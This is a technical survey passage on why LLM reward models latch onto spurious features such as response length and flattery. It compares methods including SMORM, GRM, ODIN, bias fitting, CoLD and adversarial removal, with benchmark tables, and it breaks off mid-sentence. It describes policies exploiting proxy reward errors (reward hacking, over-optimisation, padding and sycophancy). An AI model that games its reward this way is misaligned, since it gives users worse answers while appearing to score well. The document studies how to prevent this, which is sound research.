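Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM from two open language models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They took the preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. When training on 400,000 pairs, they used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores as attribute labels, and when training on 40,000, they used HelpSteer2's human ratings.

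They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRM, one of their comparison methods. GRM also adds a second task, but that task is text generation, which needs no concept labels. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of GRM's four variants in each row.

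| Model size | Preference pairs | Attribute labels | Ordinary reward model | GRM | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 68.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% |

SMORM beats the ordinary model by 3.5 to 9.3 points. GRM achieves 72% to 91% of that gain without any attribute labels, although these figures are slightly inflated because its best variant was picked after the results were known.

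Hard chat is the most relevant category because its worse answers often look better on the surface. SMORM raised the 2B model's accuracy in this category from 38.0% to 45.5% with the larger dataset and from 37.5% to 44.1% with the smaller one. Both results are still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model still scores the worse answer higher in most pairs.

The attribute heads gained more from joint training than the reward head did. A 7B model trained only on HelpSteer2's attributes scored 66.0% on RewardBench when Zhang and colleagues averaged its attribute scores. Joint training with 40,000 preference pairs raised this to 79.9%. With learned attribute weights as well, the 7B model reached 89.0%, slightly above the 88.8% of a 70B model trained on the same attribute labels. The attribute heads evidently learn a good deal from the preferences, but if the preferences favour long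 answers, a head named "correctness" can learn to favour them too.

RM-Bench comes closer to testing for spurious features. In its hard pairs, the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed, and in its easy pairs the reverse is true. Most of SMORM's results on this benchmark are for the attribute heads. Zhang and colleagues report the reward head's overall RM-Bench scores only in a preliminary experiment with a 3B model, at 50.9% with one dataset and 49.8% with the other. These scores are no better than guessing, and they are reported without an ordinary reward model's scores for comparison.

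### What happened when policies optimised the score

Zhang and colleagues also optimised a 2B policy against each reward model. They used best-of-n with up to 405 samples per prompt, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They set PPO's KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policy near its starting point. The gold reward was the score of a 7B preference model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

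In the in-distribution tests, the proxy reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and the policy's prompts came from the same collection. When PPO used the ordinary model, the gold reward rose slowly and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With GRM, the gold reward rose quickly before it also fell, whereas with SMORM it increased throughout training. In best-of-n with 2B reward models, stronger selection lowered the gold reward with the ordinary model, soon stopped raising it with GRM, and kept raising it with SMORM.

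For the out-of-distribution tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the proxies on a different preference dataset, Skywork, and kept the Unified-Feedback prompts. At 2B, GRM improved the gold reward under PPO but reduced it under best-of-n. ODIN, which gives length its own head, did the opposite. SMORM did best under both methods. At 7B, the gold reward did not clearly decline with either the ordinary model or GRM, but SMORM still achieved a higher one.

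In these tests, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler use of attribute labels, training a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaging their scores. Under PPO, this pair beat both GRM and ODIN. Under best-of-n, it did worse than the preference model alone because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse. Such models can be very weak. For example, a 2B model trained only on UltraFeedback's attributes scored 50.6% on RewardBench. Joint training avoids this problem because the attribute heads can improve the representation without being included in the final score.

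However, the gold model may be a poor test for reliance on spurious features. In the in-distribution tests, it and the proxies learned from the same collection of preferences. If the annotators favoured long answers, both models could have learned to do so. Suppose the gold reward is $t + 0.3s$, where $t$ is true quality and $s$ is length. If padding raises $s$ by 1 and lowers $t$ by 0.1, the gold reward rises by 0.2 as the answers get worse. A falling gold curve is good evidence that a policy has exploited an error, but a rising one cannot rule out an error that the two models share. Training the proxies on Skywork reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different preference datasets often favour the same surface features. The gold model and the 7B proxies also share a base model, Mistral 7B.

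A different judge gave similar results. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the SMORM-trained policy to the ordinary one in 75.7% of cases with the smaller training set and 71.3% with the larger. The figures against GRM were 69.5% and 65.7%. But GPT-4o was told twice to consider the "level of detail", which could lead it to prefer longer answers, and the paper doesn't report response lengths for the trained policies.

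Zhang and colleagues came closest to examining how the answers changed, by scoring the policies on HelpSteer2's five attributes. Optimising the ordinary reward raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, whereas optimising SMORM raised all five. This looks like a move towards the intended features, although verbosity also rose.

The scores are also hard to trust because they came from SMORM's own attribute heads. On both the hard and easy pairs in RM-Bench, the verbosity head of a similarly trained SMORM scored concise answers higher on average than detailed ones. Either the published numbers have their sign reversed or the head measures something other than verbosity.

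### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the reward head alone does about as well as both heads together. Their Theorem 1 states that once both heads have converged, every response satisfies

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^\top h(x,y)\;\ge\;\kappa\,w^\top h(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

The left side is the average predicted score on the $K$ attributes, where $v_k$ is the head for attribute $k$. The right side is the reward multiplied by a constant $\kappa$, minus an error term $\varepsilon$. The paper concludes that a high reward guarantees respectable quality on the attributes.

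The constant is

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_k \mu^\top v_k}{K\,\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference between the representations of chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ is the average of that difference multiplied by its own transpose. Each $\mu^\top v_k$ is the amount by which chosen responses lead rejected ones on attribute $k$, on average. The theorem assumes that these leads do not add up to a negative number. It also assumes that the representation is bounded and has no redundant directions.

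The positive link between reward and attributes is largely an assumption. It is reasonable, since annotators tend to choose answers that are good in several respects, but it can also hold in a biased dataset. If verbosity is one of the attributes and annotators prefer long answers, verbosity contributes to the positive sum.

The proof does not depend on joint training either. It replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss, treats the representation as fixed and obtains $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. As in the two-feature example, these weights do not depend on the attribute data. The same bound holds for two heads fitted separately to a network trained without attribute labels. The covariance between features and attribute labels is a property of the data, whether or not anyone trains a head on it. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that the bound collapses without an attribute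 head because the covariance becomes zero.

The remaining lower bound on the attribute score can be too loose to rank two answers correctly. In the two-feature example, the wrong 400-word answer has a reward of 1.6 and an attribute score of 0, so the inequality can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $1.6\kappa$. With $\varepsilon = 1.6\kappa$, the lower bound is 0 for the wrong answer and $1.4\kappa-1.6\kappa=-0.2\kappa$ for the correct 100-word answer, which has a reward of 1.4. The wrong answer therefore has the higher bound, even though the correct answer has the higher attribute score, 1.

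Under Theorem 2, training the two kinds of head together gives each a lower mean squared error than training it alone, provided there is enough data. The proof divides the error into bias, variance due to limited data, and noise in the labels. It assumes that the bias is approximately zero and shows that the attribute data reduce the variance. But when a reward model learns from skewed preferences to score longer responses higher, the resulting error is bias, which the proof does not address.

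The theorem may still describe a real benefit. SMORM's gains on RewardBench were larger with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, as one would expect if the extra task mainly reduced variance, although the attribute labels also differed. But the labels don't have to measure intended qualities to provide this benefit. The term that reduces the variance is a sum of squares, so it is positive for almost any label that the network can predict from the same features, including word count.

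### Do the labels have to be concepts?

A direct test of whether the concepts matter would keep SMORM's data and training fixed and replace the attribute labels. One version would shuffle the scores among responses, which preserves their distribution but breaks their link to the responses' actual qualities. Another would use a predictable but irrelevant label, such as the number of commas. If accuracy rose as much with either replacement as with the real labels, the concepts could not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues did not run these controls.

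The experiment with the 3B model rules out one explanation, that the benefit comes only from additional text, because the preference pairs were derived from UltraFeedback's attribute scores and both heads were trained on that dataset. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 52.9% to 56.4%. The extra head was given finer information than which response won each pair, but a single numerical rating of overall quality might have supplied that information just as well. HelpSteer2 leaves the same doubt, because its correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same variable.

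GRM provides the best available comparison with a task that involves no concepts. A new reward head starts with random weights, and Yang and colleagues argue that training it can distort what the language model had already learned. They therefore keep the original next-word predictor and train both heads on the same representation:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

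In the simplest version, $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the chosen response. The weight $\alpha$ is small, 0.01 in the comparison with SMORM. When Yang and colleagues froze the representation and trained only a new head, accuracy on held-out pairs was lower, at 63.8% compared with 72.1% for ordinary training.

Both teams trained 2B models on Unified-Feedback and tested them on two other preference datasets, MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. SMORM's attribute labels all came from HelpSteer2.

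| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM, simplest version | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | SMORM | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM, simplest version | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 40,000 | SMORM | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

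With the smaller dataset, GRM matches SMORM on MT-Bench and beats it on HHH-Alignment. SMORM clearly beats GRM on HHH-Alignment only with 400,000 pairs. GRM therefore gets much of the apparent benefit of concept labels from a task unrelated to correctness or length.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GRM is unstable. In their own runs, with text-generation weights from 0.01 to 10, it scored roughly 45% to 65% on RewardBench and always did worse than the ordinary model. These results conflict with the GRM scores in their main comparison, which they took from the original paper. SMORM was less sensitive to its weighting, although with a weight of 10 on the attribute loss, its reward head scored slightly below the ordinary model.

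Another method without concept labels restricts how the reward is computed, which an auxiliary head does not do. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built the reward from non-negative factors, most of which training pushes towards zero. They report less over-optimisation and greater robustness when test data differ from training data.

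Earlier work on classifiers helps explain when an unrelated task can reduce dependence on a spurious feature. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on the group of examples where a model did worst, such as water birds photographed on land. The first experiment used artificial data with one intended and one spurious feature, which both pointed to the same label in 900 of 1,000 examples. The auxiliary task was to reconstruct both features from noisy versions. The intended feature varied more, so reconstructing it mattered more to this task.

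The result depended on the shared layer's capacity. The second task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94% when the layer's weights were tightly limited, but lowered it from 48% to zero when the limits were loose, because the network could then reconstruct the intended feature and still classify by the spurious one. This is the two-feature problem in a trained model. SMORM places no such limit on its representation, which has thousands of dimensions, more than enough to encode both correctness and length.

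The benefits were smaller on real data. Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models while also training them to fill in hidden words or image patches and penalizing the activity of the shared layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Only the method in the last column used labels for the spurious feature throughout training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Extra task and penalty | Spurious-feature labels |
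|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Sentence inference | 67.6% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Bird images | 85.4% | 87.5% | 93.9% |

The choice of task also mattered. On a smaller set of comments, filling in hidden words raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 69.4%, but predicting the next word left it at 67.3%. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Labels for the spurious feature helped more on all three datasets, and much more on two.

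### Putting the extra signal into the reward

An auxiliary signal has a more direct effect when it enters the preference loss. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. Each prompt came with four responses from different sources, so that differences in style would tend to cancel out. They then froze the decoder and used its error $s(x,y)$ to train the reward model with the loss

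$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k\,[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)]\big)$$

The effect follows from a substitution. If $q=r+ks$, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for $q$, so training makes $q$ equal to the ordinary reward $r_0$. The new reward is therefore

$$r(x,y)=r_0(x,y)-k\,s(x,y)$$

In the two-feature example, each extra 100 words would add 0.4 to the reward and subtract $k$ times the resulting increase in reconstruction error. The reward would depend less on length only if padding made the prompt harder to reconstruct.

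Extra heads usually do change what the reward depends on. The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a version rewritten to be longer or more flattering in 87.7% of cases. It was lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, so the decoder had not simply learned human preferences.

Lu and colleagues tested the reward models on longer and shorter versions of answers, meant to have the same content. An ordinary 9B model's preferences split about 75 to 25 between the two lengths, and the new model's split 52 to 48. In 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%, the new model also preferred a long answer that stayed on topic to a long one that drifted. Unlike most of SMORM's tests, this one changes a feature and measures how the score responds.

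Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the 9B model and from 72.5% to 74.5% for a 2B model. With best-of-8 sampling, answers became 3% shorter on average. The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

The method did worse on safety, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.1% for the 2B model and from 89.7% to 88.2% for the 9B model. A refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request, but it may reveal little about what the user asked. Lu and colleagues reduced this drop by switching off the extra term for the about 7% of training pairs in which the chosen answer had a much higher error than the rejected one.

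## Does a separate head for length take length out of the reward?

Even with attribute heads for intended qualities, the reward head can still use length. Another approach trains a separate head to predict length, then discards that head before training the policy. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the version that several later papers use as their baseline.

### How ODIN splits the score

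ODIN puts two linear heads on a shared representation $h$, a quality head $r^Q = w_Q^\top h$ and a length head $r^L = w_L^\top h$. It applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to their sum, $r^Q + r^L$. This loss alone does not separate quality from length, because the sum is equivalent to a single linear head with weights $w_Q + w_L$, and the preferences do not determine how to divide those weights between the two heads.

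A second loss makes the division. Writing $s$ for the response's length in tokens, it is

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, s)\big| - \rho(r^L, s)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, calculated over each training batch. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it.

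A third loss, $|w_Q^\top w_L|$, pushes the two heads towards perpendicular directions in the representation. Perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores, because the covariance of the scores is $w_Q^\top \Sigma\, w_L$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. This loss therefore supplements the correlation loss but could not replace it.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra losses while measuring nothing. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which stores the size of a weight vector separately from its direction. After training, they drop the length head and use only $r^Q$ for reinforcement learning.

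In the 80:20 example, the length head would ideally carry all the weight on length. Discarding that head would then leave only the correctness cue, as reweighting does.

### ODIN's results

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In their test pairs, annotators had chosen the longer response 66% of the time. The table reports correlation as Kendall's $\tau$, which compares rankings and so does not assume a linear relationship.

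| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears, and accuracy falls by 0.9 points. But when the better response is the shorter one, ODIN still picks it only 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The last two columns imply that ODIN prefers the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A model that was 69% accurate whether the better response was longer or shorter would prefer the longer one in about 56% of pairs.

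The results for trained policies are more favourable. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each reward model under different settings, had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, and recorded the best score at each average length. With both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, ODIN gave better policies than the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary model's policies also had reward clipping, a length penalty and a larger search over settings.

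In a human study, eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts from policies with similar average lengths. They preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths tested, by a margin that grew with length. Because the average lengths were similar, this is good evidence that ODIN improves a policy's answers at a given length. It is weaker evidence about other data distributions, and ODIN lowered the gold reward under PPO in Zhang and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests.

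### Zero correlation is not independence

A score is independent of length if its distribution is the same at every length. Zero Pearson correlation requires only that the best-fit line of score against length be flat. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally common and score 0, 1 and 0. The Pearson correlation and Kendall's $\tau$ are both zero, but padding a 100-word answer to 200 words raises its score from 0 to 1.

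Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a length bias even when reward is linear in length within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 0 and 1. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher.

A network can reduce ODIN's correlation loss by lowering all its scores on prompts that attract long answers. The Bradley-Terry loss permits this because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no comparison. Lamparth and colleagues note that such a shift changes the measured reliance on a feature but not the optimal policy. Reducing the loss this way may be why ODIN still preferred the longer response in most pairs, although Chen and colleagues did not report correlations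 within prompts. Fein and colleagues raise the same concern about best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

Zero correlation can also conceal a bias against length. In the 80:20 data, let $t$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be 1 for the longer answer in a pair and 0 for the shorter. The correlation between $t$ and $s$ is 0.6. Suppose the annotators care only about correctness, and the two heads learn

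$$r^Q = t - 0.6\,s, \qquad r^L = 0.6\,s$$

Suppose the quality head outputs $t - 0.6s$ and the length head outputs $0.6s$, where $s$ is length. Their sum is $t$, which gets every comparison right. The length head correlates perfectly with length, and the quality head has zero correlation with it. The network can also store $t - 0.6s$ and $s$ in perpendicular directions, which satisfies the orthogonality loss. But when the length head is removed, every long answer loses 0.6 points, although no annotator objected to length.

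Requiring the reward to be fully independent of length would not solve this problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations because it is zero only when two quantities are independent. But as with Ng and colleagues' theorem, requiring independence would also exclude correctness from the reward if correct answers tended to be longer. The relevant test is whether the score changes when only the answer's length changes.

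Correlation and independence also depend on the data used to measure them. Lamparth and colleagues show that a reward with zero linear reliance on length in one set of answers will generally have some in another set, such as the answers a trained policy writes.

### Fitting a curve instead of a line

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, directly address curved relations between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. They then train a small network to output, from the response's length alone, a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, they continue training the reward model on preferences while penalising its correlation with the small network's output. They alternate between training the two networks, eight steps each, so that the fitted curve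 is updated as the bias changes.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, declining slightly in some cases. A straight line would misestimate the bias at both ends of the length range.

If the small network could learn any curve, a zero correlation with its output would mean that the average reward was the same at every length. This condition is stricter than ODIN's and rules out the example with scores of 0, 1 and 0, but the reward can still depend on length. Suppose short answers always score 0.5, while long ones score 0 or 1 with equal probability. The averages match, but if a policy samples two short and two long answers, the highest-scoring one is long three times out of four.

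Zhao and colleagues tested their method on two base models, using conversations in which annotators had rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rates measure how often GPT-4 preferred best-of-8 answers to the starting model's, with a statistical correction for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter | Length-corrected win rate | Average tokens |
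|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Gemma2-9B | Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

Bias fitting brings the two accuracies much closer together than ODIN does, and overall accuracy stays within a point of the ordinary model's. Its win rate is 1.2 points higher than ODIN's with one base model and 3.2 points higher with the other. When the reward models instead relabel preference pairs for training a policy, the gains over ODIN are 3.3 and 1.5 points.

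### A small network as the biased expert

An earlier method tries to keep length out of the reward without measuring it. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a product of experts, which multiplies the outputs of two models and trains the combination on preferences. The main expert has 7 billion parameters, while the small one has 560 million, learns at a higher rate and receives inputs with random noise added. Shen and colleagues expected the small expert to pick up only coarse cues such as length, leaving the main expert to learn what people wanted. They discarded the small expert before running PPO.

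The separate head modestly reduced the reward's correlation with length. For three base models, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. For the third model, the trained policy's answers averaged 586 tokens, which was shorter than the 689 with an ordinary reward model but still longer than the starting model's 513. Human judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

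The training does not restrict the small "biased" expert to learning length. In a comparison of four model sizes, its accuracy on preference pairs stayed within one percentage point of the main expert's. At 560 million parameters, the biased expert's accuracy was 56.4%, roughly what a rule that picks the longer answer would achieve on similar data. At 7.1 billion, it was 66.7%, so at that size the expert had learned much more than length, and discarding it could also discard useful information about quality.

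### Length bias in step-by-step reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution separately. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened mathematical reasoning steps without changing their content and found that an existing process reward model scored the longer versions higher.

CoLD trains a bias estimator $b$ alongside the reward model $r$. The training strengthens the estimator's correlation with length, weakens the reward model's, and requires the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ to predict whether a step is correct. The score used for selection is

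$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha s$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Zheng and colleagues present the first term as subtracting the estimated bias. In this rearranged form, however, a larger bias estimate lowers the score only if $r$ is below $c$, and raises it if $r$ is above. Only the last term, an ordinary length penalty, always counts against longer steps.

The method nevertheless improved accuracy on math problems. When it selected among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. On easier problems from GSM-Plus, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.8%. With solutions from two weaker models, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Because mathematical answers are either right or wrong, these gains do not depend on a judge that may be biased toward long or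 short answers.

Much of the shortening came from the plain length penalty. Without it, accuracy on MATH500 was still 48.2%, but the chosen solutions had an average length of 495, not far below the ordinary model's 556. The penalty alone shortened solutions without improving accuracy on that benchmark, so the accuracy gain seems to come from learning to judge correctness.

### When longer answers are better

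Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length is sometimes part of what people want. Someone who asks for a beginner's explanation may need detail that would be unwanted in the answer to a narrow factual question. Removing length from the reward for every prompt would remove this legitimate preference along with the bias.

They keep ODIN's two heads and its correlation and orthogonality losses, but do not discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and produces a weight $g(x)$, which gives the reward

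$$r = r^Q + g(x)\,r^L$$

They trained this model, an ordinary one and ODIN on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
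| Prompt-dependent | −0.02 | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

ODIN lost 4.3 points of accuracy here, far more than in its original test, and did better when the chosen response was shorter. GPT-4o judged ODIN's policy slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 28% wins and 31% losses. The prompt-dependent model's policy did better, with 37% wins and 28% losses.

The argument is sound, but this evidence only partly supports it. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer response won, whatever the prompt asked for. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a rule that always picks the longer response would score 100% on such pairs. A fall in accuracy on these pairs may therefore mean that the model has lost a legitimate preference or that it has stopped using a shortcut. The prompt head has the same difficulty because it learns $g(x)$ from the annotators' choices. If they reward padding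 on medical questions, it will learn to favor long answers to them.

The prompt-dependent correction also gave mixed results on other data. It was more accurate than the ordinary model on general conversations (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%). In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MATH500, it chose longer solutions than the ordinary process reward model and got fewer problems right with each of the three solution generators.

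ODIN's decorrelation did not transfer fully either. The ODIN model's correlation with length was −0.07 on WebGPT but 0.23 on the general conversations, where the ordinary model's was 0.66. When Bu and colleagues trained ODIN from a 13-billion-parameter base model, the correlation on WebGPT fell only from 0.27 to 0.23.

Developers can also make a correction too strong. Wang and colleagues found that the more heavily they weighted their invariance penalty, the higher their reward model ranked short answers. To find the right strength, developers need outside evidence, such as padded pairs or official answers, just as they do when a correctness label is biased by length.

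### Why the feature needs a name and a measure

Length is an unusually convenient target because it is easy to count. Chen and colleagues assume that labels exist for every part of the reward except one, since no method can separate hidden factors from data alone without assumptions about the model and the data. In ODIN, "quality" is what remains of the reward after removing length, so if annotators also reward flattery or confident phrasing, the quality head can learn to reward them too.

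*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by using a batch of scored responses to correct a finished reward model's scores. But the developer still has to choose which feature to correct for. The product of experts needs no measurements, but it assumes that whatever a small, noisy network learns is bias.

For a feature such as flattery, someone has to provide the labels, and their errors matter in different ways. Let the label be $v = f + e$, where $f$ is the true amount of flattery and $e$ is the error. Then

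$$\mathrm{Cov}(r^Q, v) = \mathrm{Cov}(r^Q, f) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^Q, e)$$

If the errors are random, the last term is zero, and with enough data a quality head that is uncorrelated with the label is also uncorrelated with flattery. Systematic errors do not cancel, so if annotators mark ordinary warmth as flattery, removing the reward's correlation with the label can make the reward penalise warmth. If they notice compliments but miss a subtle willingness to agree with the user, the quality head can keep rewarding it.

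A developer could add a head for each spurious feature, but would first have to discover those features, and bias substitution would remain a risk. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during reinforcement learning, for example, the policy's answers became shorter but also overconfident.

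## Does adversarial training remove a spurious feature?

ODIN discards its length head after training, but the representation $h$ still encodes length, and the quality head can still use it. Adversarial removal aims to erase length from $h$ itself, so that no head can use it.

### One training step

The method trains two networks against each other. The encoder produces $h$, and the adversary predicts the unwanted feature from $h$. In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky introduced a simple way to train both at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer passes $h$ to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient (which determines how each weight changes) by −1. A single training step then improves the adversary's predictions and adjusts the encoder to make the feature harder to predict.

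Suppose $h$ is one number, $\theta$ for a long answer and $-\theta$ for a short one, and the adversary estimates the probability that an answer is long as $\sigma(\phi h)$. With $\theta = \phi = 1$, the adversary gives the right label a probability of 0.73. At a learning rate of 1, the ordinary gradient would raise both weights by 0.27. The adversary's weight $\phi$ therefore rises to 1.27, but the encoder receives the reversed gradient, so $\theta$ falls to 0.73. The probability of the right label drops to 0.72 after this step and to 0.63 after a second.

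The third step takes $\theta$ past zero, to −0.17, so long answers now have a negative $h$ and short ones a positive $h$. The adversary still predicts "long" when $h$ is positive, so it gives the right label a probability of only 0.43, which is worse than guessing. But the representation still encodes length in the sign of $h$, and a new classifier trained from scratch would be right every time. Smaller steps only delay the overshoot in this example.

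A reward model must also predict preferences, so the full objective combines the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\theta,w)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The encoder $\theta$ and the reward head $w$ minimise the whole expression. The adversary $\phi$ maximises it by minimising its own prediction loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much preference accuracy the encoder trades for a higher adversary loss.

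### When annotators' goals match their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this objective on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of answer pairs. In one part, the prompts ask for assistance and the labels mark the more helpful answer. In the other, the prompts try to provoke harmful behaviour and the labels mark the more harmless answer. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness preference.

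They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons from this material. The sets differ in how often the annotator's objective matches the type of prompt. When the two match 100% of the time, as in the original dataset, helpfulness judgments exist only for ordinary requests. At 50%, the objective and prompt type are unrelated.

All three reward models start from fixed Llama-3-8B representations. The base model takes the objective as an extra input. The multihead model learns a shared representation with a separate reward head for each objective. The adversarial model adds an adversary to the multihead design. Real data would not record the prompt type, so the adversary predicts the objective as a stand-in. The table gives accuracy on inconsistent test pairs, in which the objective does not match the prompt type.

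| Match between objective and prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The separate heads help most when the match is weak, and the adversary helps most when the match is strong but incomplete. At a 90% match, the adversary adds 2.6 points to the multihead model. Replacing another 3,000 consistent comparisons with inconsistent ones, which lowers the match to 80%, adds 2.3 points. On consistent pairs, the adversarial model scores 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the multihead model.

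At 100%, all three models stay below 55%, and the base model does best. At that level, no training example shows how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge a provocative prompt, and erasing the prompt type from the representation does not add that information. Like reweighting, adversarial removal needs some examples with this overlap.

At 50%, the objective is random with respect to the text, so the adversary has nothing real to predict. It still adds 0.8 points, which suggests a small part of its benefit elsewhere is mostly unrelated to removing prompt type.

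### CausalRM and its reversed adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without labels for the spurious feature. Their model, CausalRM, maps $h$ to two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512. The reward head reads only $z^c$. Training minimises

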